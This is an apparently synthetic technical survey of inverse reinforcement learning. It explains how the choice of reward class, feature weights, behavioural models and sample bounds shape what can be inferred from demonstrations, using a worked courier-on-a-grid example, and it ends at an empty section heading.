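# Choosing the Space of Reward Functions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning

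## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and why the candidate rewards must be limited

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives a number for each situation and action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with behaviour, usually a skilled person's, and returns a reward function that would explain it. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early algorithms for it. Economists were already studying a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the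 two fields arrived at very similar formulas.

Writing a reward by hand is hard. A programmer who wants a self-driving car has to list everything a good driver cares about and then, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, put a number on how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Copying the driver's actions avoids the need to write a reward, but it covers only the recorded situations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that studies an expert's routes across a city. Memorising a right turn at one junction doesn't help the robot at a junction the expert never visited, but if it has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through the new junction. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference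 function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

An IRL user who wants to know the expert's preferences needs the reward itself to be right. If the goal is only to reproduce the expert's behaviour, a wrong reward is acceptable as long as it leads to the right behaviour, as Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In both cases, an IRL algorithm can return only a reward from the set of candidates it searches, called its reward class. A person has to choose that set before any data arrive, and the choice determines a good deal that one might otherwise attribute to the data.

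### The environment, the policy and the return

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever came before. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and the return of that sequence is its discounted total reward, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The expected return of a policy is

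$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

One can do the same sum by place instead of by time. Let the occupancy measure

$$d_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

record how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

Most of the theory of IRL uses this identity. It expresses a policy's return as a linear function of the reward, weighted by the policy's occupancy measure, which describes where the policy goes and does not depend on the reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward, so no reward can explain why an expert followed one and not the other.

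In the inverse problem, the observer knows every part of the MDP except the reward $r$. Steinhardt and Evans write this reward-free process as MDP∖R. The observer also has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions. Theorists often study an idealised version in which the observer knows the expert's exact policy, as if from unlimited demonstrations. This version is useful because any ambiguity that remains in it can't be resolved by more data.

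Some authors let the reward also depend on the next state $s'$. In a single environment this adds nothing, since replacing $r(s,a,s')$ with its average over next states leaves every policy's score unchanged. Skalse and Abate point out that the average depends on the transition probabilities, so two rewards that are interchangeable in one environment can give the same policy different scores in another.

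### Three models of the expert

An algorithm must assume how a reward produces behaviour in order to infer the reward from that behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioural model and find that most IRL algorithms use one of three such models.

The simplest assumption is that the expert is exactly optimal. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly ever after:

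$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

An optimal expert gives positive probability only to actions that maximise $Q^*(s,a)$. Ng and Russell used this model, but a single suboptimal action by the expert contradicts it.

Boltzmann-rational experts make mistakes, and make expensive ones less often:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

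The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the expert chooses the better action. When two actions differ in value by 1, the expert takes the better one 73 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99 percent of the time at $\beta = 5$.

A soft-optimal expert maximises something slightly different, the return plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big],$$

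where $H$ is the entropy of the choice at each state and $\alpha$ is the weight on it. The best policy for this objective is unique and again has the exponential form, but with "soft" values in place of $Q^*$:

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\big), \qquad \pi(a|s) \propto \exp\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

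The last two models have similar formulas but can predict quite different behaviour. For example, an expert might choose between a corridor with one exit and a hall with four, where every exit is equally good and equally far away. $Q^*$ is the same for both choices, so the Boltzmann expert enters the hall half the time. The soft value of the hall is higher by $\alpha \log 4$ because it has four good exits instead of one, and with $\gamma$ close to 1 the soft-optimal expert enters it about four times in five. Rawat and Rust describe the Boltzmann model as treating randomness as error in optimisation. Its values assume that the expert will act optimally from then on, even though the same expert will make later errors too. The soft values take the later randomness into account.

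Rawat and Rust note that it isn't obvious why a person would care about entropy. In the economists' account, the expert doesn't care about it and always takes the best action, but also responds to passing private considerations that the observer can't see. If these considerations follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, the observer sees exactly the soft-optimal probabilities. Skalse and Abate instead read the entropy term as roughly capturing caution about small errors. A person of limited ability may well prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because small errors matter more on the faster route.

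All three are crude next to real human decision-making, and an error in the behavioural model can carry over into the inferred reward.

### The zero reward fits every optimal expert

If the reward is zero everywhere, then $Q^*(s,a) = 0$ for every state and action, so every action attains the maximum and every policy is optimal. The zero reward is therefore consistent with anything the expert did. The same is true of any constant reward $c$, because every policy then earns $c/(1-\gamma)$.

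This is the extreme case of a general problem. For rewards that depend only on the state, Ng and Russell found the exact condition for a given policy to be optimal. Relabel the actions so that the expert takes $a_1$ in every state, and write $P_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The expert is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0,$$

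where $R$ is the vector of state rewards and the inequality holds in every row. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is just the list of long-run values under the expert's policy. So the condition requires that one step of the expert's action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as one step of any alternative.

Setting $R = 0$ satisfies the condition with equality. Each row is a linear inequality with zero on the right-hand side, so the sum of any two acceptable reward vectors is also acceptable, as is any positive multiple of either. The acceptable rewards therefore form a cone with its tip at zero. More demonstrations can improve an observer's knowledge of the expert's policy, and so of the cone, but they can't single out one reward inside it.

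Ng and Russell therefore added rules for picking one reward. They preferred rewards that make the expert's action beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and they penalised the total size of the rewards, which pushes most entries to zero. These rules are sensible, but they are assumptions that the behaviour gives no evidence for. Rawat and Rust report Ramachandran and Amir's result that the margin rule returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which amounts to assuming in advance that rewards are sparse. Bayesian IRL computes a probability for every candidate reward instead of returning just one. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a principled way to handle the ambiguity, but one that still requires choosing the prior with care.

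A noisy expert seems to offer a way out. Under the zero reward a Boltzmann or soft-optimal expert would act uniformly at random, so any pattern in the behaviour rules the zero reward out. Another trivial answer takes its place. With $\alpha = 1$, set $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s)$, where $\pi$ is the expert's own policy. Every soft state value is then zero, since $\log \sum_a \pi(a|s) = \log 1 = 0$, and the soft-optimal policy for this reward is $\pi$ itself. The fit is perfect, and the "reward" only restates what the expert does. Nor is it alone. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the whole family for a finite horizon. In the stationary case it reads

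$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + \nu(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \nu(s'),$$

for any function $\nu$ of the state whatever. The freedom to add such differences of state values is what the field calls potential-based shaping.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. A policy contains $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, while a table of rewards for state-action pairs contains $|S||A|$. The table therefore has one extra number per state, which matches the one value per state in $\nu$. Rawat and Rust note that economists often close the gap by fixing the reward of one action in every state, and that if they fix it wrongly, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but can make wrong predictions for a changed environment. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace back to Russell's 1998 paper the observation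 that the problem is ill-posed even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so any single answer depends partly on the choice of candidate rewards.

### What a reward class has to provide

The class should contain a good approximation to the true reward, but it need not contain the true reward itself. Suppose a candidate differs from the true reward by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state-action pair. Then the return of any policy under the candidate differs from its true return by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The policy that is best for the candidate falls short of the true optimum by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, since the candidate can overestimate the return of that policy and underestimate the return of the best one. At $\gamma = 0.95$ this bound is $40\varepsilon$. These bounds don't depend on the transition probabilities, so they still hold when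 the reward is used in a new environment. For a single environment, requiring the rewards to be close at every state-action pair is stricter than necessary, because doubling every reward can change every entry of the table without changing any optimal decision.

A rich class can contain the true reward and still be of little use, because thousands of its members may fit the available demonstrations equally well. So the class should also be one for which few demonstrations suffice, since demonstrations are often hard to obtain. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robotics laboratory can easily vary an object's mass or friction, while every demonstration requires a skilled operator. The usual measure of a class's size for this purpose is the logarithm of the number of candidates, because bounds on the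 number of demonstrations needed tend to grow with that logarithm.

The search also has to be computable. Unlike ordinary curve-fitting, IRL must solve a planning problem to test each candidate reward, because it has to work out what behaviour the reward implies. Gammelli and colleagues describe the typical algorithm as a loop that adjusts the reward, re-optimises the policy for it, and repeats until nothing changes. Rawat and Rust give operation counts for the planning step. One sweep of the basic method, which updates the value of every state from the values of its successors, takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, and many sweeps are necessary when $\gamma$ is near 1. Policy iteration, the main alternative, converges in a few rounds, but each round takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations.

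Some methods avoid planning again for each candidate reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of $K$ known features, one estimator from economics estimates the expert's policy directly from the data, solves $K+1$ linear systems once, and reuses the solutions for any new weights. However, noise in the estimated policy causes errors in the estimated weights.

The size of a class of reward functions doesn't determine how hard it is to search. Ng and Russell's condition is a set of linear inequalities, so when the observer has the expert's exact policy, linear programming can efficiently search every possible assignment of rewards to states, even though that class is huge. A class of short programs can have few members and still offer no better search method than trying them one by one.

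### A courier on a grid

A small example helps distinguish these demands. A courier moves on a 10 by 10 grid, where each cell is road, grass or puddle. A flag records whether the courier is carrying a parcel, switching on at the depot and off at the customer's door. The 100 cells and two flag settings give 200 states. Every candidate reward function includes the same reward for a delivery, which the observer knows. The observer doesn't know the penalty for stepping on each kind of ground. The courier actually avoids grass only when carrying a parcel, perhaps because a fall on wet grass is worse with a parcel in hand.

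The flag has to be part of the state, because a reward that depends only on the cell cannot penalize grass on the way to the customer without also penalizing it on the way back. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that, in some environments, there are tasks no Markov reward can express. A designer who leaves a relevant fact out of the state rules out some reward functions before choosing the reward class.

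The smallest of three example classes has four weights, one for each surface and one for carrying, and adds the ones that apply. A slightly larger class has six weights, one for each combination of surface and carrying flag. The largest is a free table with one entry for each of the 200 states. If each number can take 11 values, such as the whole numbers from −5 to 5, the classes have the following sizes.

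| Reward class | Numbers to set | Candidates | Natural logarithm | Can grass cost something only with a parcel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface plus carrying | 4 | 14,641 | 9.6 | No |
| Surface by carrying | 6 | 1,771,561 | 14.4 | Yes |
| Free table | 200 | about $10^{208}$ | 480 | Yes |

The four-weight class fails because the weight on carrying is the same on every surface, so it cancels out in any comparison of grass with road. If two routes of equal length connect the same cells, one over grass and one over road, an additive reward gives the road the same advantage whether or not the courier is carrying a parcel. The real courier prefers the road in one case and has no preference in the other.

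This failure is easy to miss in the data. Suppose the additive reward gives −2 for each road cell, −4 for each grass cell and an extra +2 for each step taken with a parcel. The courier can cross one grass cell or go round it over three road cells. Without discounting, an empty-handed courier gets −4 for crossing and −6 for going round, so it crosses. With a parcel, the totals are −2 and 0, so it goes round. On a map where every choice is of this sort, the additive reward reproduces the real courier's habit exactly, but only because the carrying bonus reduces the penalty for taking extra steps. On a map where the routes are equally long, the same reward makes an empty-handed courier avoid grass that the real one would be willing to cross.

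Adding two weights fixes this and raises the logarithm only from 9.6 to 14.4. The free table can represent the same reward, but its logarithm is 480, and it has an entry for each cell rather than each surface. How the courier treats grass in one corner of the map therefore doesn't constrain the entry for grass in another corner. If the city turns a road into a lawn, the table has no reward value for the new lawn.

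The classes rank in the same order by how much computation a brute-force search needs. With four moves per state, a planning sweep takes about 160,000 operations. At $\gamma = 0.95$, shrinking the error a thousandfold takes roughly 135 sweeps, or about 22 million operations per candidate. At a billion operations a second, trying every candidate takes about five minutes for the four-weight class and ten and a half hours for the six-weight class. Trying every candidate is infeasible for the table, so any method that uses one has to exploit structure, as the linear program does, or follow a gradient.

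The six-weight class looks like the obvious choice here only because we were told which combination mattered when the courier was described. A designer working from real behaviour doesn't have that information, and including a weight for every combination of properties soon makes the class as large as the table.

### Five ways to choose, and where they part

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng took the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, so the designer chooses the features and the method infers their weights from the demonstrations. Other methods keep the weighted sum but construct or learn the features from the demonstrations. A neural network can replace the weighted sum, with regularisation (penalties and constraints on the fit) to stop it from accounting for every possible behaviour. Researchers have also written rewards as programs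 or formal task descriptions, which can express complicated rules if those rules can be stated briefly. The remaining option is to keep every reward that is consistent with the behaviour instead of picking one.

The disagreements among these approaches are about how many more demonstrations a richer class of rewards requires, whether behaviour is enough to identify a reward that still works in a new environment, and what happens when the true reward is not among the candidates.

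## Rewards as weighted sums of chosen features

The most economical of the standard reward classes writes the reward as

$$r(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a).$$

The reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features $\phi_i$. The designer chooses the features, and the algorithm looks for the weights $w$. The courier's six-weight class has this form, so whatever the algorithm learns about one patch of grass applies to every other patch. Because the reward is linear in the weights, much of IRL also reduces to geometry in $k$ dimensions, however many states the environment has.

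### From linear programs to feature expectations

Ng and Russell's optimality condition is a set of inequalities that are linear in the rewards of the states. If the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features, its long-run value under the expert's policy is a sum, with the same weights, of the values obtained by treating each feature as the whole reward. The inequalities are therefore linear in the weights too, and the linear program solves for $k$ weights instead of $|S|$ rewards. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* used this weighted-sum form for state spaces too large to tabulate.

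Later work refined the programs. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires the expert's action to beat every alternative by a margin of 1, with slack variables to allow for any shortfall. This is a convex quadratic program, so a standard solver finds its global optimum. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) works out how strong Ng and Russell's penalty on the size of the rewards can be before the program returns the zero reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) includes a program for cases like the courier's, where the observer knows part of the reward. The known part enters the inequalities as a constant, so a zero penalty on every surface satisfies them only if the delivery reward alone explains the courier's routes.

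These programs need the expert's whole policy. For the case where the observer has only recorded trajectories, Ng and Russell proposed a loop, which The Gradient describes: find weights under which the expert outscores the policies generated so far, plan for those weights, add the new policy to the list and repeat. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar loop and proved that it works. Their proof starts from the identity that expresses return through the occupancy measure. With a linear reward it becomes

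$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\; w\cdot\phi(s,a) = w\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature under the policy. These $k$ numbers determine the policy's return under every reward in the class.

Now suppose the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every weight vector of length at most 1 satisfies

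$$|w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The true weights are one such vector, so the learner does as well as the expert to within $\varepsilon$ without identifying them. The ambiguity that troubled Ng and Russell is harmless here because the guarantee holds for every candidate vector. But it holds only in the environment of the demonstrations. If the roads change, the learner needs weights to plan again.

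### The apprenticeship-learning loop

Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities and has a planner that can solve the MDP for any given reward. The learner estimates $\mu_E$ by averaging the discounted feature totals of the demonstrations. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Take any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin $t$.
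3. If $t \le \varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, plan for the reward $w\cdot\phi$, add the resulting policy and its feature expectations to the list, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the problem that a support vector machine solves to separate the expert's point from the learner's points. The margin $t$ equals the distance from $\mu_E$ to the nearest weighted average of the learner's points. When the loop stops, some weighted average is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_E$. The learner can achieve that average by choosing one of its policies at random at the start of each run, using the weights as probabilities, and following it throughout. It never needs more than $k+1$ policies.

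Suppose the courier's trip to the customer can cross 0 or 3 cells of grass, and the trip back can cross 0, 3 or 10, with all routes equally long. Two features count the grass cells crossed per round trip, the first with a parcel and the second without. The real courier avoids grass on the way out but doesn't care on the way back, and happens to return by the 3-cell route, so $\mu_E = (0,3)$.

The learner starts with a policy at $(3,3)$. The best separating weights are $(-1, 0)$, with a margin of 3. Planning with these weights removes grass from the outward trip but leaves the return routes tied. If the planner breaks the tie by avoiding grass there too, the next policy is at $(0,0)$. The expert's point is now 2.1 away from the line between the learner's two points, and the separating weights are about $(-0.7, 0.7)$. These reward an empty-handed courier for walking on grass, so the next policy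 is at $(0,10)$. The loop then stops, because avoiding grass on 70 percent of return trips and crossing ten cells of it on the other 30 percent gives exactly the expert's average of 3.

The learner has matched the expert exactly on both features, but it never takes the expert's return route, and the last weights it used reward grass, though the courier has no liking for it. Neither is a problem if only the two features matter, but anyone who wanted to know what the courier likes would be badly misled.

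Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after on the order of $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$ rounds, which doesn't depend on the number of states. They tested it on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 square regions, each with its own feature, where about a tenth of the regions carried a reward. The learner needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions. It needed fewer still when the experimenters specified which regions had non-zero rewards, which is direct evidence for keeping the feature list short.

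In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including a courteous style and one that hit as many cars as possible. Judged by eye, the learner reproduced all five using 15 features for lane position and distance to the nearest car. The learned weights mostly made sense but contained the same kind of noise as in the courier example. For a driver who never left the middle lane, the learned penalty on the right lane was nearly twice that on the left.

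### Choosing among the weights that fit

Three later methods give more definite answers. Their papers present them quite differently, but each can be written as a variation on one problem:

$$\min_w \Big\{ \max_\pi \big[\, w\cdot\mu(\pi) + B(\pi) \,\big] - w\cdot\mu_E \Big\}.$$

Without the term $B$, the quantity in braces is how far the expert's return falls below the best possible return under $w$. It is never negative, and $w = 0$ makes it zero, which is the zero-reward problem again. The methods differ in how they rule out $w = 0$.

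*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) uses $B(\pi)$ to measure how far a policy departs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the states it visits that the expert did not. To lower the objective, the weights must give the demonstrated path a higher reward than every other path, with a larger margin over paths that differ more from it. Among weights that do this equally well, a penalty on $\|w\|^2$ selects the smallest. The method sums the objective over several maps, using the same weights for all of them. To improve the weights, it runs an ordinary planner on each map with $B$ added to the reward, then shifts the weights towards the features of the demonstrated path and away from those of the planner's path.

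Ratliff and colleagues trained it on satellite images with features built from five colour classes. It learned to follow roads from one example path and to keep to the trees from another on the same map. Both behaviours carried over to a region it hadn't seen. They also trained a classifier to predict the expert's next step. The classifier was right 70 to 85 percent of the time but still produced poor routes.

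In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) set $B$ to zero and exclude the zero reward by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. The designer therefore has to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. They treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst relative to the expert. After each round, the opponent shifts weight towards the features on which the learner does badly. This takes on the order of $\log k$ rounds, compared with $k \log k$ for Abbeel and Ng's loop. If no allowed weights make the expert optimal, the learner does better than the expert under all of them.

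Syed and Schapire's driving experiment shows how assuming the signs of the reward weights can affect what is learned. One demonstrator drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and often left the road. Abbeel and Ng's method copied all of this behavior. Syed and Schapire's learner drove at medium speed without collisions, just as it did with no demonstrations at all. That is a good result if the demonstrator was incompetent, but if the demonstrator wanted to hit cars, the learned behavior reflects the designer's assumptions instead of the demonstrations. Syed and Schapire suggest including both a feature and its negative when the sign is in doubt, but the learner then can't outperform the expert.

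Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that many different distributions over paths have the same feature expectations. They choose the most random one, on the grounds that any other would express preferences for which the features give no evidence. When actions have certain outcomes, a path $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$ then has probability

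$$P(\zeta\mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\,w\cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Fitting $w$ by maximum likelihood means minimising $\log Z(w) - w\cdot\mu_E$. This is the common problem with $B$ equal to the policy's entropy, since $\log Z(w)$ is the largest achievable sum of expected reward and entropy.

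The objective is convex in $w$. For any fixed policy, $w\cdot\mu(\pi) + B(\pi)$ is affine in $w$, because $B$ doesn't depend on $w$. A maximum of affine functions is convex, and subtracting the linear term $w\cdot\mu_E$ leaves it convex. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The argument fails if the parameters enter the reward non-linearly, as they do in a neural network. The gradient is $\mu(\pi_w) - \mu_E$, the learner's feature expectations minus the expert's, so at the minimum the two match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

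Ziebart and colleagues state convexity only for deterministic environments and use an approximation for random ones. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes the later "causal entropy" version, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. This version corresponds to the soft-optimal expert, and the straight-line argument applies to it in random environments too, provided the learner fits feature expectations as above.

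On the courier's return trip, the maximum-entropy solution takes the 0-, 3- and 10-cell routes with probabilities of about 45, 35 and 19 percent, and the weight on grass is −0.08 per cell. That is close to the courier's true indifference to grass, and much better than the +0.7 from the earlier loop. On the outward trip, the courier carries a parcel and never crosses grass, so making the grass weight for that trip more negative always improves the fit, and no finite value is best. Ziebart and colleagues point to a standard remedy, which is to penalize the absolute size of the weights according to how uncertain the measured feature expectations are.

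Convexity doesn't make the weights unique either. Adding the same constant to all six of the courier's weights changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the objective doesn't change.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the selection rules on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road type, speed, lanes and turns. They scored each rule by the average share of a held-out trip's distance that its predicted route matched.

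| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, nothing learned | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did best on both measures. Ziebart and colleagues argue that margin methods work poorly when no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, which is common with real drivers. But maximum entropy's gain was only about six points over predicting the fastest route, and about one point over the Boltzmann model. The choice of rule seems to matter, but not hugely, once the features are fixed.

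### How many demonstrations the guarantees ask for

Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return if the number of demonstrations is

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Syed and Schapire's condition is

$$m \ge \frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is at most a third of $\varepsilon$, and smaller if the planning is inexact or the features can't represent the true reward. The factor $k$ has gone, leaving only the logarithm.

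The difference comes from how the two proofs measure distance. Abbeel and Ng bound the Euclidean length of the error vector $\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E$. For a vector of $k$ errors to be shorter than $\varepsilon$, each error must be about $\sqrt{k}$ times smaller than $\varepsilon$, which takes $k$ times as many samples. But both papers assume that the absolute weights add up to at most 1, so the loss in return can't exceed the largest single error. Each feature expectation therefore only needs to be estimated to within a fixed fraction of $\varepsilon$, and the logarithm arises because all $k$ estimates must be accurate at once.

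The table shows the results of both formulas for $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.05$, and $\varepsilon$ equal to a tenth of the largest possible return. Syed and Schapire's method needs $2k+1$ features to cover the same rewards when the signs of the weights are unknown, and the last column accounts for the extra features.

| Features $k$ | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6,600 | 11,300 |
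| 64 | 100,000 | 15,400 |
| 200 | 359,000 | 17,400 |

For the courier's six weights, the older bound is lower because its constant is smaller. With one feature for each of the 200 states, the older bound is about twenty times higher. Syed and Schapire don't count the difference as an advantage of their algorithm because, after corresponding with Abbeel, they believed their sharper analysis applied to the earlier method too. Ziebart and colleagues also report a logarithmic dependence for maximum entropy.

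All these numbers are far above what the experiments needed. Abbeel and Ng's driving learner had 15 features and used a single two-minute demonstration per driving style, while their formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations at the same settings. The bounds are worst-case guarantees, useful mainly for showing how the data requirement grows. Both grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times the data.

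Logarithmic growth also occurs when rewards aren't weighted sums. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* adapts Syed and Schapire's approach to one-step decisions, where a model learns to answer questions from examples of correct answers. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards.

### Someone has to know the features

All of this assumes that the designer has listed the right features. Suppose the courier's designer chose the four-weight class, with a feature for each surface and one for carrying. The real courier crosses no grass while carrying the parcel out and three cells of grass on the way back. A learner that crosses three cells of grass with the parcel and none on the way back has the same totals of grass and road and the same number of steps with a parcel. It matches all four features exactly, even though it carries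 every parcel over the wet grass that the courier avoids when carrying one.

The designer cannot tell from this procedure whether the features are good or useless. The expert is a policy, so its feature expectations are always achievable, and with enough data the loop stops with a small margin in either case. Maximum-margin planning can give some evidence of bad features, because the demonstrated path may not beat the alternatives under any weights, but an expert's mistakes can cause the same failure.

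Abbeel and Ng show that performance degrades in proportion to the largest error in the best linear approximation to the true reward, but the constant of proportionality can be large. Suppose a step on grass with a parcel lowers the reward by $c$, and the ground has no other effect on the reward. The closest four-weight reward is then wrong by $c/4$ at some steps. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a learner that matches the four features perfectly can fall short of the expert by as much as $10c$.

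Vroman built a small environment where no choice of weights gives the right behaviour. States can be red, striped, both or neither, and only a state that is both earns a reward. From the starting state, one route alternates between red and striped states, another alternates in the opposite order, and a third is worth nothing whatever the weights. The correct route reaches a red and striped state every third step. Let the weights be $x$ for red and $y$ for striped, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. Ignoring the small chance that an action fails, the correct route is worth $2.7(x+y)$ and the two alternating routes are worth $4.5(x+y)$ on average. At least one alternating route therefore looks better than the correct one whenever $x+y$ is positive. If $x+y$ is negative, the third route looks better. In Vroman's test, a linear method did worse than choosing at random.

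A linear reward has to be linear only in the weights, so the features can be any functions of the state, including products of simpler features. A single feature for "red and striped" solves Vroman's problem, and one for "grass and carrying" solves the courier's. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for every state-action pair, the class of linear rewards contains every reward function.

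The logarithmic bound strengthens this reply. Twenty yes-or-no properties have about a million possible products. At the settings used above, using all these products as features instead of just the 20 properties raises Syed and Schapire's requirement only from about 13,000 demonstrations to about 33,000. Computation is a more serious obstacle, since the learner has to track a million feature expectations for every policy it tries.

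The bound also assumes that the absolute weights add up to at most 1. A reward for having exactly one of two properties is $a + b - 2ab$, whose absolute weights add up to 4. The estimates must then be four times as precise, which takes sixteen times as many demonstrations. Rules involving more properties can require far more.

Even when the right product is on the list, the demonstrations may not single it out. If the courier only carries parcels in the morning, "grass and carrying" and "grass and morning" look the same in every recording. A learner that puts the weight on the wrong one will behave correctly until the company adds an afternoon shift. The sample bounds don't cover this failure, because they concern performance in the original environment. A longer list of features makes such coincidences more likely.

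The designer could instead take the features from a neural network trained on another task, such as recognising objects in images, and learn only the weights on its outputs. The network stays fixed, so the problem remains convex and the sample bounds still hold. But the bounds take the error of the best linear approximation as given, and no theorem here shows that this error is small for features trained on another task. An image network would probably distinguish grass from road, but its outputs cannot show whether the courier is carrying a parcel in a closed bag.

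## Rewards whose features are built or learned from data

A designer doesn't have to list a million products of features if the algorithm can build the few it needs. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no properties, and a conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each one. That allows $3^{20}$ conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. But if a reward uses only three of them, with 11 possible values for each weight, there are about $e^{71}$ possible rewards, compared with $e^{480}$ for the courier's free table. An algorithm can keep every conjunction available and still work with a fairly small class, provided it prefers rewards with few conjunctions and adds another only when the existing ones can't explain the demonstrations. Finding the right three conjunctions is harder, because no algorithm can try every set of three.

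### Conjunctions built from simple features

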